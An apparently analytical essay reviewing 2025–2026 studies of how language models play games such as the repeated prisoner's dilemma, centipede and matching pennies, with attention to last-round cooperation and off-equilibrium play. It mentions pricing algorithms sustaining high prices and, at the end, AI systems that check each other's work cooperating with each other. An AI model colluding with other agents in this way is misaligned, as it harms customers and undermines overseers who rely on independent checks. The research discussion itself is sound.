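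High prices also do not require punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), by Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and colleagues, proves this for a market with two sellers. The first uses an algorithm that learns to do about as well as the best single price would have done in hindsight, and the second then chooses its pricing with that algorithm in place. Prices stay well above the competitive level even if the second seller's prices never react to anything.

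Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for customers who buy from the cheaper seller and will pay up to 1. Competition would push the price towards 0. But if the second seller picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 each time, a first seller charging *p* makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, so it learns to charge 0.5. Customers then pay 0.375 on average. The first seller would learn to undercut a steady price of 0.49, but random prices give it no steady price to undercut.

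A regulator who looked only for punishment after price cuts would miss this case.

### Cooperation in a known last round

Language models learn from text, including game theory textbooks, and then from further training on many kinds of task. Developers do not usually train them on one game until their behaviour settles. A model may therefore be able to explain backward induction without applying it when it plays. It may also apply backward induction and still cooperate.

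Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 51,906 trials with 25 models and 38 games. The prompts stated the number of rounds, described the payoffs in words and gave the actions neutral labels such as J and F. In ten-round cooperation games, several models that had cooperated at similar rates in round 9 behaved very differently in round 10:

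| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | Under 1% |

A selfish player would defect in round 10 of a prisoner's dilemma. By Affonso's account, people cooperate there 10% to 20% of the time.

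The figures pool ten games, and equilibrium does not predict zero cooperation in all of them. In one, a commons game, sharing a resource without exhausting it is an equilibrium. The frontier models also played each game only once against each opponent. Affonso gives the number of ten-round games per frontier model as seven in one place and as 56 to 90 in another. The percentages fit the larger numbers, since 56.9% is 41 games out of 72. On that basis, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 45% to 68%, so the gap between it and the Gemini Pro models is unlikely to be due to chance.

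The frontier models all played against fixed strategies rather than each other. Some of these opponents defected without provocation, so the experiment shows how the models play after histories that two cooperators would never produce. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. The figures were 78% and 3% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 84% and 0.3% for Gemini 3 Flash.

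Affonso compares the Gemini models to permanent retaliation and the Claude models to tit for tat. These rates cannot distinguish the two strategies, since a player using either would never cooperate immediately after a defection. The strategies differ in whether the player cooperates again once the opponent does, which a rate based only on the previous round does not show.

The paper suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, because their written reasoning mentions fairness even in the last round. It also acknowledges that they may simply not apply backward induction. The numbers for Claude Opus 4.6 also fit a simpler description, in which the model often copies its opponent and ignores the end of the game. A player that did this, copying as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did, would cooperate in 57% of last rounds if about three in five opponents had cooperated in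 round 9. The model's cooperation rate barely changed between rounds 9 and 10.

Extended reasoning changed cooperation rates little. Across all the cooperation games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without it and 39.3% with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than its ordinary model, V3. These averages count against the idea that models cooperate only because they fail to think ahead, since more reasoning should then reduce cooperation. However, the averages cover all rounds and do not isolate the last one.

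### Choices at every point in a centipede game

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested off-path play more directly in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. They gave eight language models a six-move centipede game and asked for a choice at every move, telling the model each time that both players had passed until then. The equilibrium is to take immediately, so every later move is off the equilibrium path.

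The payoffs, with the first mover's written first, were:

| Move | Player | If the player takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 30, 10 |
| 2 | Ben | 20, 60 |
| 3 | Ana | 90, 30 |
| 4 | Ben | 40, 120 |
| 5 | Ana | 150, 50 |
| 6 | Ben | 60, 180 |

If Ben passed at move 6, both players got 0 in one version and 140 in the other. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning and used the probabilities for the first token of the answer to measure how likely the models were to take.

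GPT-5.1 passed at every move of the version that ended in an equal split. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took almost every time from move 3 onwards. In the version that ended with nothing, GPT-5.1 mostly passed early on but was much more likely to take in the second half of the game.

Doubt about the other player can justify passing at move 1, where Ana needs only a one-in-seven chance that Ben will pass, but not GPT-5.1's passing at the end of the equal-split game. At move 6, Ben chooses between 180 and 140 for himself, and nobody moves after him. At move 5, Ana gets 150 by taking, and 60 or 140 by passing. A selfish player would take at both moves, even without using backward induction. GPT-5.1 was also among the five models that almost always answered questions about the payoffs correctly, so it probably didn't misread them. Its choices look more like a preference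 for the equal split, or for the larger total, than a failure to reason backwards.

Agreement with the equilibrium was poor evidence that a model understood the game. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B chose to take on most moves, as the equilibrium prescribes, but both usually failed the test about the payoffs. A model that always takes when it can will match the equilibrium without any reasoning about the game.

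Saponara and colleagues then told the models to act on preferences they had measured in people. They expressed each preference as an angle, which is 0° for someone who ignores other people's payoffs and larger for someone who gives them more weight. The models could connect a stated preference to a suitable choice. In the equal-split game, the fitted chance of taking at move 3 was about 78% for an angle of 0° and 35% for 37°, a common value among the human participants.

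The models' preferences without such instructions are harder to determine. When the researchers measured the models' own angles, the results changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, and they did not predict how the models played.

### Announcing the end of the game

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, varied what models knew about a game's length. Two copies of a model each chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended at the first attack. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player were attacking alone, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Every game had at most ten rounds, but only some players knew this.

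All 80 games of known length ended in an attack, 60 of them in the first round, compared with 52 of 80 games of unknown length. The version of Claude Sonnet in the experiment never attacked when the length was unknown, but all its games ended in an attack when the length was known. Its restraint therefore depended on not knowing when the game would end, which is evidence against both an unconditional preference for peace and an inability to reason about the end of a game.

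The models often worked through the argument step by step in their written reasoning. One Gemini player wrote, "I will use backward induction," and concluded that attacking immediately was the only subgame-perfect strategy.

The instructions did not establish that conclusion, because they ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and points add up over the rounds. In round 10 both players attack. In round 9, a player who expects restraint gets 4 by attacking, which ends the game, and 3 + 2 = 5 by waiting. Restraint until the last round is then subgame-perfect too. Backward induction does lead to attacking in round 1 if the ranking applies only to how the game ends, or if attacking while the other player waits is worth much more. This problem does not arise in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting does not cancel the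 remaining rounds. The models may have recognised a familiar type of problem and given its textbook answer.

Chupilkin treats the written reasoning as text that accompanies a choice, not as reliable evidence of its cause. The experiment also reveals little about behaviour off the equilibrium path, because an attack leaves no later rounds in which to retaliate or forgive.

### Stories and bare payoffs

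Models can behave differently when a game is presented as a story. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on six simple games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Across 15 models, 39% of the outcomes fell short of the best total payoff.

Both players move once and at the same time, so there are no off-path histories to test. The benchmark is more useful for distinguishing models that prefer to cooperate from models that cannot find the equilibrium. When given only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, without the stories, the models defected, which is the equilibrium choice, about 91% of the time on average. With the stories, they reached the cooperative outcome in 47% of cases. Most of the models could evidently find the dominant action, so their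 cooperation in the stories does not show that they failed to find it.

It doesn't show that they knowingly gave up their own payoff either. A story about weapons involves civilians, accidents and moral blame, and a model that takes these into account is no longer playing a game with the payoffs in the table. The models also varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.5 cooperating in 98% of the prisoner's dilemma stories and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

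### Newer models and games without shared gains

One way to exclude generosity is to use games in which players gain nothing by cooperating. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a version of matching pennies. One player wins more when the choices match, and the other wins more when they differ. Each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice.

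In the most lopsided version, the first player's equilibrium strategy is to choose each side half the time. With reasoning switched on, all six models chose the side with the big prize at least 95% of the time. In an earlier experiment, 96% of people did the same. An opponent who expects this can always choose the other side, which leaves the first player with about $10 a game when the base prize is $10, compared with $18.75 in equilibrium.

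Foster also asked the models to choose between two letters with given probabilities, with no opponent. None did so reliably without a random number generator. With one, they came much closer, but most remained exploitable in the game. These are one-move games, so they do not test off-path play. The results are still relevant to sequential games whose equilibria require randomisation, such as the two-town chain-store game, where the ordinary chain has to fight with probability 3/7.

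*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against programs with predictable habits. Frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, won more often than people did. Models that can learn an opponent's habits this well probably also detect when a partner would be easy to exploit, so if they still cooperate, failure to detect the opportunity is not a convincing explanation.

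In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) designed a test using small card and dice games where one player's gain is the other's loss. A script makes the opening moves to reach a part of the game that equilibrium play almost never reaches, and the model plays on from there. The researchers compare its choices with an equilibrium strategy modified to include a small chance of mistakes, so that every history can occur.

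At each decision they also ask the model, in a separate prompt, what it believes about the opponent's hidden cards or dice, and check whether its action is a best reply to that belief. This is close to what Kreps and Wilson require of a sequential equilibrium. The three models they tested, which have 12 to 14 billion parameters, did poorly on the ordinary path. In the situations where a model's choices varied with what it could see, its actions agreed with its stated beliefs at most 19 percentage points more often than chance, and one model did slightly worse than chance. The two prompts described the opponent differently, which may account for some of the mismatch. The models are also much smaller than those companies use as agents.

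### When departing from the equilibrium is a fault

Some departures from equilibrium don't help anyone who relies on the model. In Affonso's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after its opponent had defected. An opponent who noticed this would have a reason to defect more often.

Cooperation in the last round is harder to judge. Take the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and three strategies. One player uses tit for tat and so reciprocates to the end. Another does the same but always defects in round 10. The third always defects. The table gives the total for the player on the left:

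| | Reciprocates to the end | Defects in round 10 | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocates to the end** | 30 | 27 | 9 |
| **Defects in round 10** | 32 | 28 | 9 |
| **Always defects** | 14 | 14 | 10 |

Defecting in round 10 never earns less than reciprocating to the end, and it earns more against either of the first two opponents. A person who hires an agent to get the best deal could reasonably consider last-round cooperation a flaw. Here it loses at most 2 points out of 32, because the agent stops cooperating as soon as the other side does. An agent that always cooperated would get nothing from an opponent that always defected.

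Two agents that reciprocate through all 10 rounds get 30 each, while two that defect only in round 10 get 28 each. The difference grows if each tries to defect one round before the other. A disposition to cooperate in the last round can therefore benefit both agents if each can rely on the other to share it, much as a visible commitment would.

Counting on it is risky when the partner is a different model, or a new version of the same one. Cobben and colleagues found that outcomes were 6 percentage points worse on average when different models played each other than when a model played a copy of itself, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. A company that relied on GPT-5.1's tendency to pass in a centipede game would have lost that behavior by upgrading to GPT-5.4.

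Cooperation between players can also affect people outside the game. When two pricing programs cooperate, their customers pay more. An overseer would prefer that such programs defect in every round, and would prefer the same of AI systems that check each other's work.
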